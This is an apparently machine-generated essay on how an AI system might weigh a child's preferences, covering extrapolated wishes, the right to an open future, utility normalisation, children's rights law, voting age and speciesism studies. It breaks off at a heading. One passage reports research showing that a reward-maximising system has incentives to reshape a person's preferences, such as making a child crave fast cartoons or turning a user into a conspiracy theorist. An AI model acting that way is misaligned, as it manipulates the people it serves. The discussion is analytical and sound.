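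Simulating a child's growth is one way to work out what she would want, but much of the result comes from outside her. A simulated toddler needs parents, a language, a school and perhaps a religion, which all shape the adult she becomes. (She may also be a person herself, in which case somebody lives through the simulated childhood.) Growing up can change more than wisdom. One reader of the story about the aliens pointed out that an adult alien knows it will not be eaten, while a child does not. The reader would therefore make the child smarter by some process other than ageing and tell it the truth about its prospects. That removes the adult's bias, but the very clever child may still have no idea what kind of adult to become.

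Simulating the child growing up before asking what she would want seems the better method for questions about how she should live, since a three-year-old has no views on most of them. However, this method requires someone to choose which childhood to simulate.

### One child, two adults

Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out several different ways. A baby's extrapolated wishes have spread on almost everything, because she could become so many different adults.

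Suppose Mara is six months old and her parents have died. Her aunt offers to raise her in a religious farming village where children leave school at 14. Her uncle offers to raise her in a city, where she would probably go to university. Or the uncle could move to a town near the village, so that she would attend an ordinary school and spend holidays with her aunt.

A system simulates the first two childhoods and gets two thirty-year-olds. It tells each of them everything about the other's life. Village Mara loves her faith and her neighbours and thinks the other Mara is lonely. City Mara loves her research and thinks the other Mara is trapped. Neither has made a factual mistake, and each is glad of her own upbringing. Here is how they might score the options from 0 to 10:

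| Where Mara grows up | Village Mara | City Mara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| City | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Nearby town | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

If the system averages the two women's scores, the village wins, provided a point means the same to both women. If City Mara's feelings were 50% stronger than her scores suggest, the averages would be 6.5 for the village, 7.25 for the city and 7 for the town, so the city would win. The result also depends on which childhoods the system simulates. If it simulated nine village childhoods and one city childhood, the village would average 9.2. The system has not yet consulted the Mara who would grow up in the town, and she would probably like the town best.

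**A system could act only on the wishes both women share.** Both want the baby to be healthy, safe, loved and able to read. The system could act on these wishes with some confidence, and they cover much of what a baby needs, but they don't settle who should raise her. Arbital similarly recommends that when people's extrapolated wishes don't agree, a system should save them all from catastrophe but not interfere with their pizza toppings. That works for pizza because people can choose their own toppings, but Mara cannot choose her home. If the system stays out of that decision, someone else will make it. The list of shared wishes also gets shorter as the system simulates more childhoods, since a single adult from a sect that rejects medicine would be enough to remove vaccination.

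Arbital also suggests flipping a coin, if necessary, when two people want different juices and only one kind is available. This is fair when both people exist and have a claim. But only one of the two Maras will ever exist, and whichever one does will be glad of how the coin landed.

**The system could follow the preferences of the adult the child is most likely to become.** If courts usually place orphans with the nearest relative, Mara might have a 70% chance of growing up in the village without the system's involvement. Under this rule, the system would then choose the village. It would also choose a racist's life for a child who was likely to become a racist. The probabilities make sense only if the system leaves out its own influence. Otherwise, once it recommends the city and the court agrees, the likeliest adult becomes a Mara who grew up in the city, and the system can cite her approval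 as proof that it was right.

**Keep options open.** The system could ask which home would leave Mara most able to choose either life at 18. With more invented numbers:

| Where Mara grows up | Chance she could take up village life | Chance she could take up a city career |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 95% | 10% |
| City | 20% | 95% |
| Nearby town | 70% | 80% |

If the system maximizes the probability of the less likely option, it picks the town. Only this rule, of the four, lets a later Mara who will actually exist make part of the decision. It is probably the most attractive of the four, but it needs a reason why open options matter and a way to decide which options matter.

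### The right to an open future

One possible reason is the child's right to an open future, which Räsänen applied to lasting injuries. Feinberg introduced the idea in 1980 as a set of adult rights held in trust for the child. A two-month-old cannot walk down a public pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg's trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself, and presumably also against her parents. An AI system acting as trustee could respect a four-year-old's choice of cup but refuse a choice that would leave her unable to read.

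Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three versions of a child's right to an open future. The strong version requires keeping open, as far as is feasible, every option that an adult's rights protect. The moderate version requires keeping open a reasonable range of options. The weak version protects only the growth of the capacities a child will need in order to choose. The weak version is hardly controversial, but it would not settle where Mara should live, because she could learn to think for herself in either place.

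Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning supports the strong version if it supports any, and that the strong version is implausible. It is hard to see how anyone could carry it out, since a child who practises the violin for four hours a day has less time for tennis, and one who does neither may lose the chance to excel at either. The moderate version avoids this problem, but someone must then decide which options are important, and Feinberg gives no method for deciding.

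Millum also thinks the example of cutting off a baby's legs is misleading. Doing so violates a right the baby already has, the right not to be injured, and destroys a capacity instead of closing off one option among many. A right to own property does not entitle anyone to a particular house, and similarly a right to choose a career may not entitle a child to any particular career.

Millum also objects that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now, and a baby is not yet autonomous. If Amitabh lends his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. This objection is less convincing, because Amitabh can answer today and nobody needs to guess. If he were unconscious and someone had to decide whether to amputate his hand, what he would say on waking would matter a great deal. Mara is more like the unconscious Amitabh, except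 that she could grow up to be any of several different people.

*No right to an open future* concludes that the right is redundant, because any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights. This seems correct about which options to protect, since literacy deserves more protection than tennis because it is more important to Mara's life. But even if no such right exists, an AI system has a reason to keep her options open. It cannot determine which adult's judgement to trust, and a wrong decision does less damage if Mara can reverse it at 18.

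But openness is not neutral. Feinberg wanted education to help a child choose the life that best fits "his native endowment and matured disposition". The two Maras may have the same native endowment, but their matured dispositions differ. A girl who grows up in the town will learn to see the village faith as one option among several. Village Mara might say that this makes her kind of faith impossible, despite the 70% in the table.

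### Choosing for changing selves

Adults face a milder form of this problem whenever a decision will change what they value. For more than a decade, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew could not decide whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, but had noticed that people who became parents often came to value time with their children more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which of a person's values should guide such a choice. He proposes combining the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes this as treating himself as a collective rather than as one unified person.

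One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. The conservation job leaves more room for self-direction and suits her present values better. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joins the police she will come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Suppose each self scores the job as follows:

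| Job | Present Aneri | The Aneri who has that job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| Conservation | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She should join the police if only her later self counts. If her present and later selves count equally, she should choose conservation, because her present values count against a job that would satisfy her mainly by changing her.

A six-month-old has no present values about farming or universities. Mara therefore has no counterpart to Aneri's current self, only possible later selves, and each of them supports the upbringing that produced her. "I'll be glad I did it" cannot guide the choice, because it is true of both options. Pettigrew also describes the reverse case. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her current standards, but writing it would raise her standards until she wished she had never bothered. If she does not write it, she will wish she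 had. Her later self's verdict cannot settle the choice either, because she will regret whichever option she takes.

Pettigrew's approach is more useful where a child does already want something. If Mara calms down with her aunt and screams whenever her uncle holds her, one of her selves has a preference, and it should get some weight even though no adult Mara will remember it. The same goes for the alien children. Suppose a child scores being eaten at −100, while the adult it would have become scores the custom at +10. If the child's present self has only 30% of the weight, the result is

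0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23,

and the system would stop the meal. With these scores, any weight for the present child above about 9% is enough. Extrapolating each child into an adult first sets that weight to zero.

### When the system helps to make the adult

An AI system that teaches or entertains a child for fifteen years will help determine which adult she becomes, as well as predicting which one she might become.

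*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. In the standard model of a learning system, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same action can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another, and the designer has to decide which one counts.

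In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure on, and Bob ends up sincerely satisfied. A system that entertains a four-year-old could change her tastes in the same way with short, fast cartoons, which are easier to supply than whatever she would otherwise have come to enjoy. Her preferences are weaker than Bob's, so the initial penalty for changing them might be less than 100 points.

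Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, such a system will always have an incentive to change the person if it plans far enough ahead. This holds when the change is permanent and raises her average reward per step by a definite amount. For example, a change that lowers her reward by 100 points once and then raises it by one point a day makes up the loss after 100 days, and childhood lasts thousands of days. Planning only one step ahead does not remove the danger, because clickbait works in one step and the harm comes later.

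They then compare eight standards for judging the system and find problems with all of them:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's own, at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person she is at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her content |
| Initial | The person she was at the start | Can lock in her early preferences |
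| Natural shifts | The person she would have been at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better values than that |
| Constrained real-time | Her own at each moment, but the system may not alter how her values develop | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic | Her own, one step ahead | Can still influence her, and cannot plan |
| Privileged | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
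| ParetoUD | Every evaluation she could come to have | May allow only inaction |

The initial standard would be absurd for a three-year-old, because her current preferences, such as her taste in crackers, would govern the rest of her life. The final standard would allow the system to turn Mara into any kind of person, provided that she is content. "Follow the likeliest" resembles the "natural shifts" standard, which counts all the adults she might have become without the system and weights each by how likely it was.

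Carroll and colleagues put CEV under the privileged standard. Even if the designer has found the right evaluation, acting on it can lead the person away from it. They adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, but the life of a poet will make him hate being one. Similarly, a system might correctly work out that a girl would want to become a great pianist if she knew more, and make her practise so much that she comes to hate the piano.

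ParetoUD, their own proposal, requires that every evaluation a person could come to have rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. It then rules out any policy if another scores higher on some of those evaluations and no lower on the rest. In Mara's case, if inaction means that nobody looks after her, both adult Maras would score it 0. All three homes pass, and none is rated above another by both women, so the rule does not choose between them. If inaction means that the court sends her to the village as usual, the baseline scores are 10 and 2. The city and the town then fail because Village Mara rates them lower, which leaves only the village. The result therefore depends on how the designer defines inaction.

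Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and try to limit it. They argue that the right baseline for comparison depends on the context. In some settings it is minimal intervention, but for an educational system it might be a human tutor. The tutor baseline makes more sense for children, because somebody is always influencing them. But human tutors differ, and Mara's aunt and uncle would hire very different ones.

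They propose five constraints. A system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, lead to a life she endorses when she looks back, limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and protect her future options when it is unsure what she wants. Protecting her options resembles the open future but is based on uncertainty instead of a right. The constraint about endorsing her life would not help to choose between the two Maras, since both endorse theirs.

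Their limit on influence compares only a person's *average* expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a girl with a human tutor would end up with a moderate interest in religion, 50 on a scale of 100. A system that gave her an even chance of becoming a fanatic at 100 or a scornful atheist at 0 would also produce an average of 50, so it would pass. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the whole range of possible developments and their probabilities.

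The opposite danger is holding a child back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V, as the assistant slowly learns what its user values now. V also moves a fraction α of the way toward M, because the assistant influences the user, and a fraction w of the way toward E, the values that best suit the user's circumstances.

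They are interested in societies whose norms change, but the same equations can describe a girl who is growing up. Let E be the values that suit her age, moving by v each month. Leaving out her friends' influence and random changes, she ends up behind E by a steady gap of

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

If v is 1 and w is 0.5, she is 2 units behind without an assistant. With an assistant that influences her moderately (α = 0.2) but learns slowly (λ = 0.05), she is 10 units behind, because it keeps treating her as the younger child she used to be. If it learns ten times as fast (λ = 0.5), the gap falls to 2.8.

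This is a very simple model, and nobody has measured these numbers in children. But it suggests that an assistant for a child should revise its picture of her much more often than one for an adult, whose values change more slowly. Fast learning doesn't solve everything, because people in the model rely on an assistant more the better it matches their values, even if both have drifted away from what suits their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An adult in one might remember once thinking differently, but a child who has had the same assistant since she was two would have very little to compare it with.

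## Should a young child's preferences count as much as an adult's?

However well an AI system keeps up with a growing girl, she will sometimes want one thing while the adults around her want another. The system then has to decide how much her preference counts. "As much as theirs" is an attractive answer, but it can mean at least three things:

- *Equal consideration of interests*: a harm or benefit to a child matters as much as an equally large harm or benefit to an adult.
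- *Equal weight*: a child's preference counts as much as an adult's preference of the same strength.
- *Equal say*: a child has as much influence over the decision as each adult has.

People often accept one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose a two-year-old is due a measles vaccine and struggles to get away from the needle. Nearly everyone gives full weight to her interest in not catching measles but little weight to her wish to escape, although an adult who felt as strongly could leave. She also has no say in setting the vaccination schedule.

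### Equal consideration of interests

Singer argues for equal consideration on the grounds that a pain matters no less because of who feels it. If moral status comes in degrees, though, the same amount of welfare can matter less in a newborn than in an adult.

Someone who favours equality can answer that equal consideration already accounts for adults' larger stakes. A surgeon who breaks her hand may lose her career, while a toddler who breaks hers loses a few weeks of play, so equal consideration lets the surgeon's hand come first. A designer who also gave the surgeon's interests extra weight because she is capable of having a career would count the same difference twice.

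A young child usually has more at stake than an adult when a harm is lasting, because she has longer to live. If polluted air will damage people's lungs for as long as they live in a city, a girl of two may breathe it for 80 years and a man of 60 for perhaps 25. Her interest in clean air is larger, so it counts for more without any special rule for children, although McMahan's time-relative account would give less weight to the part that lies far in her future. Her extra years make no difference if the harm is one night of pain.

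The same event can harm a young child more than an adult. A night without heating annoys an adult but endangers a baby, so giving their interests equal weight already puts the baby first. Some people think children's interests should count for more because children are vulnerable, but often they are responding only to this greater harm. Vulnerability also makes mistakes harder to correct. An adult will probably complain if a system misjudges what is good for him, while a baby will cry and the system may fail to identify the cause. That is a good reason to check on the baby more often and leave a wider margin for error, but not to give her pain extra weight.

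### Equal weight and competence

A toddler is the best authority on many of the things she has preferences about, such as which song she likes or who should carry her, and expertise would not improve these choices. If she cares about one of them as much as an adult cares about a choice of their own, it is hard to see why her age should make her preference count for less.

The usual objection to giving young children's preferences equal weight concerns their competence. Baum notes that countries exclude children from elections on the grounds that they lack the intellectual and moral capacity for reasoned judgement. Competence matters outside elections too, as when a toddler reaches for a bottle of bleach only because she thinks it holds a drink.

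Adults also choose badly. They smoke, drive while tired and buy lottery tickets. If ignorance makes a child's preference count for less, it seems unfair to overlook ignorance in an adult. A consistent designer could discount any preference that depends on a false belief, whoever holds it. A toddler's choice of song would keep its full weight, her attempt to grab bleach would lose nearly all of it, and a smoker's desire for a cigarette would lose some if he believed that filters made cigarettes safe.

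This is a good argument against using age alone, but there are also reasons not to test adults. Somebody has to decide which beliefs are false, and people in power have abused that kind of authority. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. An age limit is crude, but it is much harder to apply selectively. Unlike a rule based on race or sex, it also treats people alike over a whole life, since nearly everyone is first below it and then above it.

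These replies work better for elections than for an AI system in the home, which can learn a great deal about one child. The promise that a child will get her turn later also means little if she dies at six, or if the decision can't be reversed by the time she grows up.

A system that gives children's preferences equal weight must also decide how to treat preferences that do not last. A boy may want the red cup as badly as his father wants a new job, but only for thirty seconds. If the system multiplies strength by duration, most of a toddler's wishes will count for very little, even with no discount for age, but a fear of the dark that returns every night for two years will count for a lot.

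Baum discusses people with "protected" values, which they refuse to trade for anything. One person might hold that nobody may pollute heavily, and another that nobody may restrict how people drive. If a system measured the strength of a preference by what the person would accept in exchange, both preferences would be infinitely strong, and they would conflict. A toddler who has lost her toy rabbit and refuses every substitute could also appear to have an infinitely strong preference. Capping the strength of preferences would misrepresent an adult with a real protected value, but it would probably represent the toddler more accurately, because she may have forgotten the rabbit by next week.

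### Equal say and the influence of parents

The best argument for giving children an equal say is that they will live with the results the longest. Groups without a say also tend to do badly, even when the people in charge mean well.

A two-year-old has no opinion about most of what an AI system would do. This doesn't matter if preferences get equal weight, because if she has no preference about interest rates, there is nothing to count. But if everyone gets an equal say, she still has a share of influence over interest rates, and either it goes unused or somebody else uses it for her.

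A four-year-old asked about anything beyond her own experience may well repeat what her parents think, so giving her a say could amount to giving them a second one. Supporters of children's votes reply that adults influence each other too, and that opponents of votes for women used to predict that wives would vote as their husbands told them. That is a fair warning against assuming that fifteen-year-olds would copy their parents, but it is less persuasive for toddlers. A wife could disagree with her husband and keep her ballot secret, whereas a three-year-old depends on her parents for much of what she knows and is not good at keeping secrets.

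If an AI system counted a young child's preferences, the company that runs it might shape them, for example with short, fast cartoons, and her parents might coach her on what to say. A designer could limit both problems by giving young children a say mainly about things they know first-hand, such as what hurts, who frightens them and which games bore them. Parents can teach a toddler to say she loves spinach, but it is much harder to make her eat it happily every day.

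### One toddler against three adults

A designer who accepts that a child's preferences count as much as an adult's still has to decide what makes two preferences equally strong. Suppose a household system is planning Saturday for a toddler, her parents and her grandmother. Each adult prefers the museum to the paddling pool by 2 units, while the toddler prefers the pool by 5. The gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is 100 units for each adult but 10 for the toddler, who doesn't know about most of what could go right or wrong in a life.

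If the system adds up the units, the museum wins by 6 to 5. *Range normalisation* first rescales each person's preferences so that their best outcome scores 1 and their worst 0. Each adult's preference is then worth 2/100, or 0.02, and the toddler's 5/10, or 0.50, so the pool wins by 0.50 to 0.06. Both rules count everybody once, and someone could reasonably call either one equal weighting.

A designer who thinks the toddler has too much influence might multiply her score by some weight w. Under range normalisation, the pool wins whenever

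0.50 × w > 0.06,

so it keeps winning until her weight falls below 0.12. With raw units, it wins only if 5 × w > 6, so her weight would have to be above 1.2. At any weight between 0.12 and 1.2, the scale alone decides the outcome. People could argue for a long time about whether a toddler should count for a half or a whole without affecting where this family goes on Saturday.

The system also has to choose which outcomes to rescale over. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which is mainly about how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, distinguishes *narrow* methods, which rescale within each decision, from *broad* ones, which rescale across all the decisions that might come up. If the system rescales over only the museum and the pool, everyone's preference is worth exactly 1, so the choice becomes a majority vote, which the museum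 wins by 3 to 1.

The paper rejects narrow methods for two reasons. They can recommend A over B, B over C and then C over A in three separate decisions. They also cannot take into account that a decision matters more to one party than to another, as this one seems to matter more to the toddler. But a broad method requires the system to know how she would rank the outcomes of her whole life, from best to worst, and nobody can ask her for that ranking.

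The paper's preferred method equalises the *variance*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose 99% of outcomes fall near the middle of each adult's range, with the rest split between the very top and the very bottom, while the toddler finds half of all outcomes wonderful and half terrible. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then about 5 units for everyone. Dividing by it gives the museum 1.2 and the pool 1.0.

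| Rule | Museum | Pool | Winner | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add raw units | 6 | 5 | Museum | A unit means the same in every mind |
| Range, over all outcomes | 0.06 | 0.50 | Pool | The gap between best and worst should count the same for everyone |
| Range, over these two outcomes | 3 | 1 | Museum | This decision should count the same for everyone |
| Variance, over all outcomes | 1.2 | 1.0 | Museum | The usual spread between outcomes should count the same for everyone |

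### Comparing one mind with another

Adding raw units makes sense only if the toddler's 5 and her father's 2 measure the same thing. A system cannot infer these units from her behaviour, because she may scream as loudly about the wrong cup as her father would about a car crash. A forum post, *comparing utilities*, suggests thinking of rescaling as protection against group members who exaggerate the strength of their preferences. The toddler isn't pretending, but rescaling also helps in her case because each scream counts for less if she screams about everything.

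Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, describe how to measure the strength of a preference on a scale from 0 to 1, using gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes. Suppose the grandmother thinks the museum is as good as a gamble with a 62% chance of her best outcome and a 38% chance of her worst, and the pool is as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of her best and a 40% chance of her worst. Her preference for the museum over the pool then has a strength of 0.02. Economists call the rule that adds up everyone's scores on this scale *relative utilitarianism*.

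There are mathematical arguments for this rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, if people supply only rankings, the only rules that meet a short list of reasonable conditions are dictatorships. One condition is that a group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Range normalisation violates this condition, because the toddler's other preferences affect how much their preference between A and B counts. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, considered preferences over gambles, weakened Arrow's conditions, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weaker conditions.

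Karni and Weymark derive the rule by adding a condition of impartiality. If two people disagree equally strongly about two options and nobody else prefers either one, the group should be indifferent. This condition is hard to reject, but their proof already measures strength on each person's own scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that this treats people as though they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". Using this scale is an ethical choice, so the proof cannot show that half of a toddler's scale matters as much as half of her father's. The proof also assumes that people choose consistently between gambles, and toddlers cannot answer questions about such choices.

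*Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes three reasons a designer could have for rescaling. The first is that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally good and bad for them, in which case the figures of 100 and 10 must be a mistake. The second is that the figures are right but it would be unfair to let people with a wide range dominate. The usual example is a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that everyone else would always have to give way. The third is that there is no fact about how the toddler's feelings compare with her father's, and the family just needs a fair way to agree.

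The fairness argument is less straightforward for a toddler, who is the opposite of a utility monster. Range normalisation protects her from being ignored, but if her range really is only 10, it also multiplies the weight of her every wish by ten relative to the adults'. Most household decisions hardly matter to adults but seem enormous to a two-year-old, so she would probably choose what the family did nearly every Saturday.

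The paper makes a similar objection with a moral theory in place of a toddler. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad on the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the other, so her 1% confidence is enough to forbid it. The strict theory has this much influence because it puts almost everything into two categories, permitted and forbidden. A toddler who finds everything either wonderful or terrible gains influence over her family in the same way.

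Variance normalisation gives the child less power and seems the better rule for a household, though it needs even more information about her. The family can't use any of these methods to find out whether she minds missing the pool more than her father minds missing the museum, if there is such a fact.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman took a more radical view in 1995, according to the forum summary *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*. He argued that preferences can be compared only if they have an upper and a lower limit, and that range normalisation is then the only correct method. A toddler's preferences may have an upper limit, such as a trip to the pool with ice cream, while her father can always imagine something better. If his preferences have no limit, there is no range to rescale, so they can't be compared with hers.

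Hausman also thinks the method is unfair, and concludes that well-being cannot consist in getting what one prefers. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that his arguments that only one method is correct fail. She adds that if unfair comparisons rule out a theory of well-being, they rule out other plausible theories too. The toddler still gives some support to his conclusion. Her preferences may have a narrow range because she cannot imagine much, but she could die tomorrow or have eighty good years, so her interests range widely.

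### Weights in law and medicine

Courts and health agencies have had to give children's views and lives some weight without settling this question. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989, gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her. It also requires states to give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The committee that monitors the treaty has said that this right has no minimum age, and that adults should pay attention to the play, drawings and body language of children who cannot yet talk. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration.

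The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child strongly protects children's interests and gives their preferences more weight as they mature, but it does not give them an equal say with adults. A sliding scale is sensible for a judge in a custody case, who can listen more closely to a twelve-year-old girl than to her four-year-old brother. But the convention does not quantify "due weight", so an adult who dislikes what a child wants can always decide that she is immature.

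English law has a more definite rule for medical treatment. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords upheld guidance that allowed doctors to give contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent in some circumstances. Under the resulting test, a child can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Whether she does depends on the decision, so a ten-year-old might be able to consent to a plaster on her knee but not to heart surgery.

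Unlike Article 12, the Gillick test sets a threshold, which a child can pass for one decision and fail for another. That would suit an AI system well, since it could accept a three-year-old's choice of pyjamas without letting her choose her own medicine. However, English courts have held that they can override a child's refusal of treatment even when her consent would have been enough. If only understanding mattered, her "no" should count as much as her "yes". The courts seem to be protecting her interests as well, because a child is more likely to die from refusing the treatment her doctors recommend than from accepting it.

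Health researchers once used an actual formula. A *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is one lost year of healthy life, and researchers add these up to compare the harm that different diseases do. The Global Burden of Disease study originally multiplied each year by a weight that depended on the person's age, x:

weight = C·x·e^(−βx), with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04.

The weight was zero at birth and 0.31 at age 2, peaked at 1.52 at age 25, and fell to 0.71 by age 70. A year of illness at 25 therefore counted about five times as much as a year of the same illness at 2. The main justification was that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life, so illness at 25 also harms others. This justification did not assume that toddlers suffer less.

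The formula did not count a young child's death for less than an adult's. Leaving aside a separate discount for future years, a newborn who dies instead of living to 80 loses 85.9 weighted years, while someone who dies at 25 loses 58.5, because the newborn loses all the heavily weighted years. The formula mostly gave less weight to illnesses that children recover from, such as a year of painful ear infections.

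Defenders of age weights said that they do not discriminate, because everybody passes through every age. Critics answered that if usefulness to others justifies extra weight, a doctor should also count for more than an unemployed man, which hardly anyone would accept. The study's researchers dropped age weights from the 2010 edition, published in 2012, because they had decided that a DALY should measure only lost health. The World Health Organization later dropped them from its own estimates.

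Nobody designed these weights for preferences, but we can apply them to the family's choice for Saturday. The toddler's weight relative to a 25-year-old's is 0.31/1.52, or about 0.20. This is above the 0.12 threshold, so the pool still wins under range normalisation. The museum still wins with raw units.

### Votes for children

A few people would give children an equal vote. The political scientist David Runciman has argued for a voting age of six, when most children are at school and someone can help them read a ballot. John Wall, who studies childhood, would give everyone a vote from birth, which a parent or guardian would cast until the child wanted to cast it herself.

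The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should cast votes for their children until they come of age. Members of the German parliament have proposed similar schemes without success. In 2011, Hungary's governing party considered giving mothers an extra vote but gave up the idea.

A proxy vote lets parents vote on their child's behalf, but the child has no influence over how it is used. It makes most sense as a way to protect children's interests, because politicians would have more reason to care about families. It would work less well for a gay teenager whose parents disapprove of homosexuality, since they could cast an extra vote against what he wants.

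Actual reforms have been much more modest. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and Brazil, Argentina, Ecuador and Malta also let people vote at 16. Scotland and Wales do too for their own parliaments, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to lower the age to 16 for all elections in the United Kingdom. Germany and Belgium let 16-year-olds vote in the 2024 European elections. In New Zealand, the Supreme Court declared in 2022 that the voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to be free from age discrimination. The declaration did not change the law, and a new government abandoned a bill to lower the age for local elections.

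These reforms give little support to the idea of letting toddlers vote. People who want 16-year-olds to vote usually argue that they can understand politics, and that many of them work and pay tax. A designer who accepted those arguments would still need separate reasons for deciding how much a three-year-old's preferences should count.

### Would it change the outcome?

Giving children's preferences more weight changes a decision only if children want something different from adults, and the adults are divided enough, or care little enough, to be outweighed. Children do seem to differ from adults in how much they prioritize humans over animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. The boats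 carried different numbers of people and of dogs or pigs, none of whom could swim. Participants could say if they found a choice too hard.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| One human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one human | 18% | 3% |

With 100 dogs in one boat and one human in the other, 71% of children chose to save the dogs, while 61% of adults chose to save the human. The researchers used choices such as one person or ten plates to check that the children were not just picking the larger number. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animals' minds do not seem to explain the gap.

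The children might have been choosing what they liked rather than what they thought was right, so Wilks and colleagues ran a second experiment. They asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large as in the first experiment, although these children did put humans slightly ahead of dogs.

If a quarter of voters answered like these children and the rest like these adults, with one vote each, one human would get 72.5% of the votes and one dog 13%. The human would win with or without the children's votes. With 100 dogs, the human would get at least 46% and the dogs at most 47%, depending on what the remaining people chose, so the result could be very close. If each child had only half a vote, the human would get at least 52% and win. The weight given to children can affect the result, but in this example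 only when there are a great many dogs.

A later study, *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), tested whether children care less than adults about species or about intelligence. Children aged six to ten and adults in the United States and Spain heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer than others. Even when a person and a monkey were equally clever and equally able to feel, adults favoured the person more than children did. On a scale from −1 for always saving the person to +1 for always saving the monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. The Spanish figures were −0.60 and −0.18.

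Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, and in that case the difference between adults and children was too small to be statistically reliable. When the person and all five monkeys were clever, even the adults leaned slightly toward the monkeys. Including children's preferences may therefore change the outcome least when adults already favor the monkeys because there are more of them.

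These were hypothetical choices by children aged five or over in a few Western places, and they do not show that children care more about everything. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found no overall change with age in how much moral concern children extended to others, and older children were less likely to exclude anyone or anything entirely. Younger children's sympathies may not extend to machines, since preschoolers' decisions in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* generally favoured humans over robots.

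Current AI systems may be further from children's views than adults are. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models released in 2024 and 2025 on the sinking-boat choices. The models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 animals. In a different test, they had no preference between a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental ability, so they may have been responding to intelligence more than to species. Either way, a designer would have to change a system more to make it reflect children's views on this question than to make it reflect adults' views.

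Whether that would be an improvement depends on why people change their minds as they grow up. Wilks and colleagues suggest that children learn from society that humans are special, perhaps as they find out how adults use animals. If so, children's answers may show what people think before they need to justify eating pigs. But children also learn from society that other people's feelings matter as much as their own, and few people would call that belief a prejudice. The age at which people acquire a belief does not show whether it is true, so a designer cannot use these results to decide how much weight children's preferences deserve without first deciding how much animals matter.

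## Do people who do not yet exist count?

Some decisions change who will exist, unlike the family's decision about how to spend its Saturday. If an AI system advises a government on housing or parental leave, its advice will affect how many children people have, and therefore which preferences there are to satisfy. Fehige and Wessels point out in *Preferences* (1998) that anyone making such a choice has to consider possible preferences as well as actual ones. *Population ethics* is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

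### Four ways to compare populations

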